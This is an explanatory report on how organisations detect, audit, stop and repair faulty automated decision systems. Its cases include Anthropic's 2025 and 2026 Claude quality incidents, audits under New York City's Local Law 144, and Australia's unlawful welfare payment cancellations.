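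Complaints are a weak check because they depend on who speaks up. Claimants who trust the letter, struggle to read it or are too ill to argue are not counted, and those who receive too much money are unlikely to mention it. If a fault mainly affects such people, complaints may not rise at all. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects except through reports from those affected. Appeals have the same bias and arrive later, but a successful appeal is better evidence of an error than a complaint.

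### How long real faults have gone unnoticed

There is little good data on actual detection delays. Bajaj, the independent researcher who classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, also reports median detection times of 2 hours for infrastructure failures, 5 days for model drift and 30 days for failures of the evaluation process.

The 53% labelled silent is probably better read as the share of incidents that people found and alerts did not, because these times don't fit well with the label. If people had discovered 53% of the incidents only after weeks or months, the median delay for the whole set should be at least weeks, but it is 72 hours. One incident labelled silent, a change in the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, came to light on developer forums after about a week.

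The sample has other limits besides its reliance on court records and regulatory filings. Five of the 19 silent incidents were evaluation failures, which the classification counts as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second person labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but labelled only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. That person had also written a related paper.

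Anthropic has given an unusually detailed account of three overlapping faults in how it ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Reach | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 2 September |
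| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

Although only a small share of requests were misrouted, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. The rate also varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so someone who checked only those platforms would have seen little sign of the problem.

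Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to small groups first. None of this revealed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

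Users noticed the problem first, but Anthropic began investigating only after their reports became more frequent and persistent. Reports jumped on 29 August, the day a change in traffic distribution made the misrouting worse. Engineers did not immediately connect the two, because the change looked routine and they had no clear way to match reports to recent changes. User reports later led them to the problem with Opus 3. On 12 September, 38 days after the first misrouted request, Anthropic's public status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations.

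Anthropic would probably have found the misrouting sooner by measuring it directly. It later worked out what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers, so a daily count of short requests on long-text servers might have exposed the fault without anyone judging an answer. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

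Anthropic traced new complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster, and reversed this on 7 April after users objected. The second change was the 26 March bug that made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short, which made the assistant's code worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

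Again, users reported problems early, but their reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. The company started investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the software reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) explains that employees were using different builds from the public. Two unrelated experiments also hid the March bug from engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

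Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, examined 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool uses, and published the results. According to InfoQ, she found that the assistant had gone from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported. Her data were more useful than ordinary complaints because she could compare the assistant's behaviour before and after the change.

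The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers saw a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they used a broader set of evaluations and removed instructions one line at a time. A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of test tasks and a change lowers this to 77%, an evaluation needs roughly 2,900 independent tasks before the change and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. An evaluation with a few hundred tasks will usually show no clear difference.

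## Running periodic audits

Control charts show changes in the error rate, so they miss a fault that was there from the first day. Reviewers miss mistakes in their instructions because they judge every claim by those instructions. A periodic audit can find both kinds of fault, but it is slow. An insurer that relied on yearly audits could make tens of thousands of wrong decisions before the next audit began.

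### What auditors examine

Suppose the insurer's manual says that storm cover excludes fences, while the policy itself includes them. The system follows the manual and denies every fence claim. The reviewers follow it too, so they mark those denials as correct. Auditors would compare the manual with the policy, and the policy with the law. They would also check whether the law has changed since engineers wrote the software, a problem that led to Australia's wrongful welfare cancellations.

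Auditors also examine the data. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) imagine a regional insurer that uses AI to set premiums and advertises them as fair. After some complaints, an auditor submits test applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town pay more. The cause is old accident records from a time when many young drivers lived there. Someone who checked one premium at a time would probably have found nothing wrong, because the system calculated each one as designed.

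The insurer will need records to repair its mistakes. Auditors can test these records by picking a denial from eight months ago and asking staff to produce the documents, policy wording and software version behind it. If staff can't, they will also struggle to find everyone affected by a fault.

Auditors can compare outcomes by group using the full log of decisions. If the system denies 10% of all claims but 14% of those from people over 75, the gap could reflect different kinds of claims, so auditors have to read some files to tell whether the denials were correct. If 5% of denials are wrong in one group and 10% in another, auditors would need to read about 430 denials from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly two days' work for the insurer's review team.

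Finally, auditors check whether the monitoring works. They can ask when the insurer last measured its reviewers' sensitivity and whether its AI screener processed every decision. Better still, they can plant a few wrong decisions and test complaints, then track what happens to them.

### From scope to follow-up

An audit needs a list of systems, which can be hard to get, and a precise question about each. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that one issue in a state audit was New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. If an agency forgets to report a tool, nobody will audit it.

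Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed research on audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They argue that vague instructions produce results that are hard to act on. They suggest that an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. The insurer's auditors could ask whether, between April and June, the system denied any claims that the storm clause covers.

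Auditors should then get access to the full log and draw files from it themselves, as the inspector general did with Medicare denials. Raji and colleagues cite a study of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Those audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

Advance notice can also distort what auditors find. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. In nursing homes, unannounced inspections gave better information about care, though announced ones may be better at revealing organisational problems. The insurer's auditors could therefore arrange interviews in advance but sample claims without warning.

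Each finding should include the standard, the evidence, an estimate of how many people the fault affected, the name of someone who will fix it, and a deadline for the fix. Auditors should report serious faults immediately. If they discover the fence problem on day 10 of a 60-day audit and save it for the final report, a system that makes 500 wrong decisions a day will make 25,000 more before the audit ends. Auditors should test the system again after the deadline for the fix, because a manager's assurance that the fault is gone is weak evidence.

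### Who should do the audit

The insurer's own auditors know the system and can start quickly, but they work for the company they examine. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Google later built products on such models.

An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily independent. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its product, controlled the scope and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be no different from an internal one when the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and faces few consequences.

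In the stricter sense, an independent auditor is one chosen and paid by someone other than the organisation being audited. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Raji and colleagues also cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones. None of these studies involved AI, but the incentive to please a paying client would be much the same.

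Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors went easier on sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could help, but the evidence for it is mixed, because a newcomer has to learn the system from scratch. The insurer might compromise by changing the lead auditor every few years and keeping some of the team.

Auditors also should not design the repairs. In Farley and Lansang's example, the auditor finds the stale data, plans the remedy, introduces new controls and monitors compliance in later audits. In those later audits, the auditor would be judging their own work. Raji and colleagues note that independence rules in financial auditing prohibit auditors from helping to prepare the accounts they audit.

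### How long a fault waits for an audit

If a fault starts at a random moment between two audits, it waits on average half the interval for the next one. It then continues while the auditors work. Let T be the interval, D the time from the start of the audit to the finding, and w the number of extra wrong decisions a day. If the audit is certain to find the fault:

average number of wrong decisions before the finding = w × (T/2 + D)

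If a fault causes 500 extra wrong decisions a day and begins midway between yearly audits, the insurer makes about 91,000 of them before the next audit begins. If the audit then takes 60 days to find the fault, the total is about 121,000. In the worst case, the fault begins just after an audit and causes about 212,000, including those 60 days.

| Interval between audits | Average wait | Wrong decisions before the audit | Wrong decisions by the end of a 60-day audit |
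|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 183 days | 91,000 | 121,000 |
| Six months | 91 days | 46,000 | 76,000 |
| Three months | 46 days | 23,000 | 53,000 |

Holding four times as many audits cuts the total by only 56%, because each audit still takes 60 days. With quarterly audits, that is longer than the average wait, so the insurer would gain more from faster audits than from more frequent ones.

If each yearly audit has a 50% chance of catching the fault, the insurer makes about 274,000 wrong decisions on average before the audit that catches it begins. A CUSUM on 400 random reviews a day detects a sudden rise of this size after about 3,000 wrong decisions. The insurer should therefore rely on audits only for faults that daily reviews can't reveal, and have auditors check that the daily reviews work.

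### Systems that change between audits

An audit examines an AI system at one point in time, and the system can change before the audit ends. An insurer that releases a new version every two weeks would replace its system four times during a 60-day audit. A fault that lasts 40 days has only an 11% chance of being live on the day a yearly audit begins. Auditors can still find it if they examine decisions from the whole year. That is too late to prevent the wrong denials, but the insurer could still pay the claimants.

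*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that audit standards go out of date in the same way. In less than a year, ChatGPT switched to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to handle and create images. A standard written for the original product would not have covered these uses.

One remedy is to start an audit whenever the system changes. If auditors begin on the day of a release, examine only what changed and report within 10 days, a fault that causes 500 wrong decisions a day will cause about 5,000 before they find it. But 26 such audits a year would take 260 days of work, so the insurer has to decide which changes warrant one. A new model or a rewritten clause clearly does. Small changes are harder to judge because some turn out to be serious. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers made a traffic change they thought was routine,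 but it greatly worsened a misrouting fault.

The insurer also needs an audit after outside events that affect its decisions, such as a court ruling on a common clause, even if the software hasn't changed. Manheim and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT began to link several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that text-only models could not act this way, so no internal audit had tested for it. A sensible schedule would combine a full audit each year with short ones after important changes inside or outside the company.

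### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of mandatory annual audits. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and it requires those employers to have an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

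The audit compares how different sexes, races and ethnic groups fare. For tools that select applicants, auditors calculate the share of each group that the tool advances. They then calculate the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

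Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark for audits. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result. An employer that ignores a bad result could still face a discrimination claim, because New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to expressly allow claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect.

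Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose 50 more people apply without stating their sex, and 10 of them advance. If those 10 were all men and the other 40 all women, the selection rates would be 60/110 for men and 40/140 for women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.52. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

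For tools that score applicants, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide differences among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, women have a ninth of the men's chance of an interview.

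The impact ratio also doesn't measure errors. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 on average, although it would be useless for finding good candidates. The insurer has the same problem if it compares only denial rates. Equal rates for two groups don't mean the denials are correct, or that each group has the same share of wrong ones.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke New York City's AI hiring law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. The law covers a tool if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI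 hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs its criteria, so they can't tell an employer the law doesn't cover from one that ignores it.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for 18 months and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report says that more than 98% use software to track applicants. That software often includes automated screening, but the law probably doesn't cover all of it.

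The published audits are a self-selected sample, as are the denials that patients appeal. In the 13 distinct reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Employers with worse results may have dropped the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to it, and the published reports can't show how often either happened.

Comparing audits over time is also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers and auditors replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, and they knew of no central public collection of audits. If employers had to file each audit with the city, researchers could check whether tools improved from year to year without spending hundreds of hours searching.

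### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, calling the enforcement system ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the department responsible, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

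The department had received very few complaints in two years, and it told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a few test calls showed that the complaints system was unreliable. Most of the calls did not reach the right place, so the lack of complaints was weak evidence of compliance.

The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the independence of a company's auditor, the data and how the company published the results, among other matters. If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, its reviewers caught about 6% of them. The reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

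The 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of companies that had published audits, so they were not a random sample. The comparison shows that the department checked badly, but not how many employers in the city break the law. Companies that published nothing may well have worse records.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, train staff and review bias audits more thoroughly. Citing limited resources, it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found or to research why complaints were so rare. Without that research, a year with few complaints will still be hard to interpret.

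The department may now have more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the Comptroller published the findings 29 months after enforcement began, so the weaknesses could have affected job applicants long before then.

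### Current duties to monitor, audit and report

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release under a written plan and to report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. Providers will usually have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and less time in the most serious cases.

The deadline runs from awareness of the fault, so it doesn't shorten the delay in detecting it. In the insurer's timeline, the claims department recognises the fault on day 30, so a report would be due by day 45, five days after the fix. The insurer might not have to report at all, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't specifically mention claims.

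American insurers answer mainly to state regulators. The regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, which many states have since issued. It describes the written programme insurers should keep for governing and testing their AI systems, and the information regulators may request. It doesn't specify how many claims an insurer should review or what error rate is acceptable. The association has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questions for examiners, which states began to pilot in 2026.

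Illinois SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The state's separate rules on AI in employment, in force since January 2026, rely on anti-discrimination law and notices to workers. Draft regulations would require a new notice within 30 days of adopting a substantially updated system, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The update would trigger only this notice, not a test of the system.

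Connecticut's new employment law borrows parts of New York City's but leaves out compulsory bias audits, and it too relies on notices. It does allow evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test. Notices help people complain, but an applicant who knows an AI tool was involved still can't see how it treated other applicants.

A draft federal bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). As drafted, it might block state audit requirements for companies that build models, but it would probably leave in place state rules for employers and insurers that use them.

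### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

Manheim and colleagues argue that current approaches to auditing AI can do harm. An internal audit easily turns into "safety-washing", where a company uses the audit to look responsible without reducing the risk. Industry-written standards lack credibility and undermine better ones, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Their argument draws on other industries, and they do not measure how often AI audits mislead people.

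New York's experience gives the argument some support. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that said the law required companies to prove their hiring software free of racial and gender bias. The law only required them to publish some ratios, even if the ratios were bad. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Clearview claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the ACLU, but that did not address legal objections to how it had collected people's faces.

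Still, a weak audit can leave useful evidence. Researchers could criticise New York's audits, and the Comptroller could recheck the city's review, because employers had to publish the audits. A secret audit with a reassuring summary is more dangerous. If it led the insurer to cut its daily reviews, the insurer would be worse off than with no audit.

Farley and Lansang draw a more hopeful lesson from financial auditing. They want governments to require AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public oversight, and they expect the resulting trust to help the technology advance. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors of public companies. Enron, an energy company, had paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and its accounts had overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

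Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The study and the randomised trial of environmental audits are together good evidence that oversight and independent payment improve audits, but weaker evidence that they would make AI audits good enough.

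The disagreement is partly about how fast standards must change. Manheim and colleagues also want a public standards board, but they want it to keep revising its methods and to examine how companies develop their systems as well as the finished product. They are probably right about the most advanced general-purpose models, whose abilities are hard to predict. The insurer's problem is easier because a storm clause means the same thing whichever model reads it. Auditors can keep the same standard and test the system on a new sample of claims each year, so that nobody can tune it to a known test.

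Auditors can also limit false assurance by stating what they could have missed. Suppose they read 300 randomly chosen denials and find no errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of all denials could still be wrong, even if the auditors recognise every error they see. At 10,000 denials a day, that would be up to 100 wrong denials a day, and auditors should report that figure next to the clean result.

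## Stopping a faulty system and repairing its past decisions

The insurer's system makes 5,000 of its 20,000 wrong denials after the claims department recognises the fault. The insurer could prevent those 5,000 by suspending denials under the misread clause until the correction is ready. Staff can do this quickly only if the insurer has already decided when to suspend denials, who may order it and what happens to claims in the meantime.

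### What to settle before a fault appears

A stop threshold is a result that triggers a stop without further debate. Suppose staff review 100 claims a day that involve a clause affected by the latest release, and the insurer suspends denials under that clause if they find five errors in a day. If the system gets 10% of those claims wrong, as in the earlier example, this rule has a 98% chance of triggering a stop on the first day. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, it causes a false stop about once in 17 years.

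Counting errors won't reveal every fault. If the manual wrongly excludes fences, reviewers who follow it will never find five errors. For a legal mistake, the threshold has to be a level of doubt, such as a lawyer's written opinion that a rule may be unlawful.

The insurer also has to name the people who can order a stop. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight must be explicitly assigned, and that overseers need both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do it. At the insurer, reviewers can recognise a wrong denial but can't change the live system, while engineers can change it but may not know the denial is wrong. One solution is to let the head of the review team suspend denials under a single clause for 48 hours, and to require a director to extend or end the suspension. Both need deputies, because a fault that someone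 recognises on Friday evening causes more than 1,000 extra wrong denials if nobody can order a stop until Monday morning.

How the insurer handles claims during a fault depends on how much of the system it stops. If it switched off the whole system, 100,000 claims a day would go to a team that can review 400. But suppose the system denies only 1,000 claims a day under the misread clause, half of them wrongly. If reviewers take over just those 1,000, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 6,000 after ten days. That is tolerable because the corrected system can decide the waiting claims once it goes live. The insurer could also pay small claims at once and accept some overpayments. Either way, engineers have to build a switch for individual clauses in advance, and someone has to keep reviewing a few random claims in case another fault appears.

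The hardest question is what to do while nobody is sure there is a fault. Let q be the probability that the system is faulty, H the daily harm of running a faulty system and C the daily cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is better if:

q × H > (1 − q) × C, which means q > C/(C + H)

If a day of wrong denials does ten times as much harm as a day of needless delay, the insurer should stop the system once the probability of a fault exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. But organisations often keep a system running until they have proof of a fault.

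### A change in Australian law that the software missed

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows what happens when an organisation has settled none of this. The system, which penalises job seekers, is largely rule-based and doesn't use machine learning, but an AI system working from an outdated rule could cause the same problem. The main account is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies.

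Australians on income support have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks, which the government calls mutual obligations. Private employment firms, known as providers, record demerits against people who don't meet these obligations. After enough demerits, a job seeker enters a "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. For the third, they lose four weeks' payment and have to apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the penalties.

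Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if a job seeker had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. For example, they could spare someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The software did not change. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse for a third failure. Officials took part in every case, but they did not consider the new question, and the process had no step for deciding that someone without an excuse should still keep the payment. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, and this seems a good example.

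The mistake began while DEWR was drafting the amendment. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and described a meeting on the subject as "critically important". DEWR replied that it intended the bill to support existing processes, not change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

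Neither agency's quality checks found the error. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that the tests also compared the software with the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they would probably have marked every cancellation as correct even if they had reviewed them all.

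### How long the cancellations continued

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The new law takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue warn that cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | DEWR receives the final advice |
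| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's head describes the problem to a Senate committee |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts to contact the people affected |

On the Ombudsman's dates, the detection delay was about 17 months, from April 2022 to September 2023, and the stopping delay was almost 10 months, from then until July 2024. DEWR wrote in December 2025 that it "became concerned" in July 2024, which would mean there was almost no stopping delay. An organisation that dates its own recognition of a fault can make its response look fast, so outsiders should ask when somebody first put the problem in writing.

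The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second investigation, reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people over 818 days, an average of 1.2 cancellations a day. If they were spread evenly and the lawyers' warning came in mid-September 2023, about 630 took place before the warning and 350 after it. An immediate pause would have prevented those 350, and a pause on receipt of the draft advice in mid-March 2024 would have prevented about 130. The true numbers could differ a good deal if cancellations were more common in some months than others.

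After the warning, DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers it unclear whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, but says DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice in March. He concludes that DEWR "chose to pass the risk of the consequences" to job seekers. DEWR was consulting its advisers during these months, and he accepts that some events slowed it down. But DEWR eventually acted before receiving the final advice, which weakens the case for having waited after March.

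DEWR had good reason to pause the cancellations even in September 2023. Its later compensation figures average about A$1,440 per person, roughly four weeks of benefit. If DEWR had paused and the cancellations had turned out to be lawful, the government would have paid about A$500,000 to some 350 people who were not due it. Because it didn't pause, those people lost the same amount. In money alone, the loss from wrongly continuing (H) equals the loss from wrongly pausing (C), so under the formula a pause is justified once a fault is more likely than not. But the basic payment is already below estimates of the poverty line, so losing A$1,440 harms a job seeker far more than it harms the government. If the harm is ten times greater, a 9% chance that the cancellations were unlawful would have justified a pause. A written warning from outside lawyers probably made the chance at least that high.

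DEWR could have committed in advance to pausing any penalty 30 days after a legal warning unless a senior lawyer confirmed in writing that the penalty was lawful. This rule would have left time for legal checks and still prevented about 320 cancellations.

### A pause with gaps

The July pause covered only one kind of cancellation. The system went on to wrongly cancel the payments of 45 more people under another section of the law, which covers job seekers who do not get back in touch with their provider within four weeks. DEWR did not pause those cancellations until 24 September 2024. Adding the 45 to the other 964 gives 1,009, which is probably why Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, reported that the error affected more than 1,000 job seekers.

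The 2022 amendment also gave officials discretion over the smaller penalties of one or two weeks' payment. DEWR let those continue until 6 March 2025, eight months after it paused the cancellations. The figure of 964 people does not cover these smaller penalties. When an organisation stops one type of faulty decision, it should immediately look for others that depend on the same rule.

Warning letters can also continue after an agency pauses the decisions they warn about. In February 2025, seven months after payment cancellations had stopped, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that another failure could lead to cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this misleading and said it may have caused undue stress. DEWR did not publish revised guidelines for providers until June 2025.

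Restarting has taken much longer than stopping. DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the work required substantial changes to IT systems, procedures and staff training, according to Shepparton News. The government set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Caution is warranted because DEWR's fixes for two earlier software errors caused a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

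In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Duggan promised to resume the paused penalties only once he was satisfied they would operate lawfully. Cancellations for failing to get back in touch and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. People Matters (2026) reports that the cancellations for repeated failures, which affected the 964, should return in the first quarter of 2027.

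Duggan's condition leaves the decision to the head of the department that made the mistake. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), five groups on DEWR's own reference group jointly object that DEWR has not adequately shown how it will prevent further unlawful decisions. One also complains that the department still lacks the digital protections framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers that the 2022 law required. The groups want to abolish the penalty system, so they would probably object to any restart. But an outside check before the restart, such as an independent review of a few hundred test cases, would have made DEWR's assurance easier to trust.

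### Finding the people affected

An organisation needs records to repair its past decisions. Besides the material that reviewers and auditors need, it should keep each person's contact details and a list of everyone it told about the decision. It also has to suspend routine deletion as soon as it suspects a fault. If the insurer deleted claim files after two years, it could not repair a fault like Australia's, which ran for more than two years before anyone stopped it.

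Staff should then search the records for every decision the fault could have affected, whether or not anyone complained. The search is straightforward if the system logs the rule behind each decision. DEWR, for example, could list all 985 cancellations because they fell under one paragraph of the law.

The result depends heavily on how the organisation defines the fault. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five groups, estimates that DEWR illegally cancelled payments to about 310,000 people, more than 300 times the official figure. It appears to be counting mostly people whose payments were cancelled because they failed to get back in touch. There were over 80,000 such cancellations in one year before the pause. The estimate is the advocacy group's own, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman has noted the concern without endorsing the number. If the group is even partly right, the 964 are a small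 share of those owed money.

Searching the records also protects people who are unlikely to complain. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments DEWR unlawfully cancelled, but only 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

### Reversing and repaying

A reversal should undo both the decision and its consequences. Job seekers whose payments DEWR cancelled had to reapply and returned to the start of the Penalty Zone, so paying them four weeks' money would not be enough to restore their earlier position. If the insurer wrongly refused a claim, the claimant may have taken out a loan for repairs or lost a discount on the next policy.

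DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if officials had used their discretion properly. It reviewed each case from its own records and, where those were insufficient, asked the person for more information. By 1 December 2025, the results were:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| DEWR recommended compensation from its own records | 603 |
| DEWR recommended compensation after the person sent more information | 37 |
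| DEWR recommended compensation after a second look at its records | 11 |
| No compensation recommended | 313 |
| Total | 964 |

DEWR had paid 604 of the 651 people by then, about A$873,000 in total. The earliest victims had waited more than three years for the first letter.

DEWR asked 361 people for more information, and only 54 (15%) replied. Of those, 37 (69%) received compensation. If the other 307 had replied and succeeded at the same rate, about 210 more people would have been compensated. That estimate is probably too high, since people with strong cases are more likely to reply. But failing to reply is weak evidence that someone had no case, because DEWR was asking people to reconstruct events from up to three years earlier, and its first letter did not give the date of the cancellation.

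The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair. He argued that the cancellations were unlawful even if a lawful process might have reached the same result, and that the burden of proof should not fall on people who had not caused the error. DEWR replied that the compensation scheme it used requires each person's loss to be assessed individually. This reply has some merit, because one of the 603 people had received another benefit for the same period and had lost nothing.

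Paying everyone would have been simpler. Paying the 313 people who received no compensation about A$1,440 each would have cost another A$450,000, less whatever DEWR saved by not reviewing 985 cases individually. Some people would have received money that a lawful decision would have denied them. That seems acceptable when the sums are small, the organisation caused the error, and the rest are paid quickly as a result. For larger claims, such as the insurer's denials of major repairs, checking each file makes more sense.

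People could also make a separate claim for further losses, such as interest on money they had borrowed, but nobody had done so by December 2025. The 964 people who lost four weeks' payment were on very low incomes, so some of them probably had such costs. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to help people describe all their losses, including stress and trauma, before it decided on compensation.

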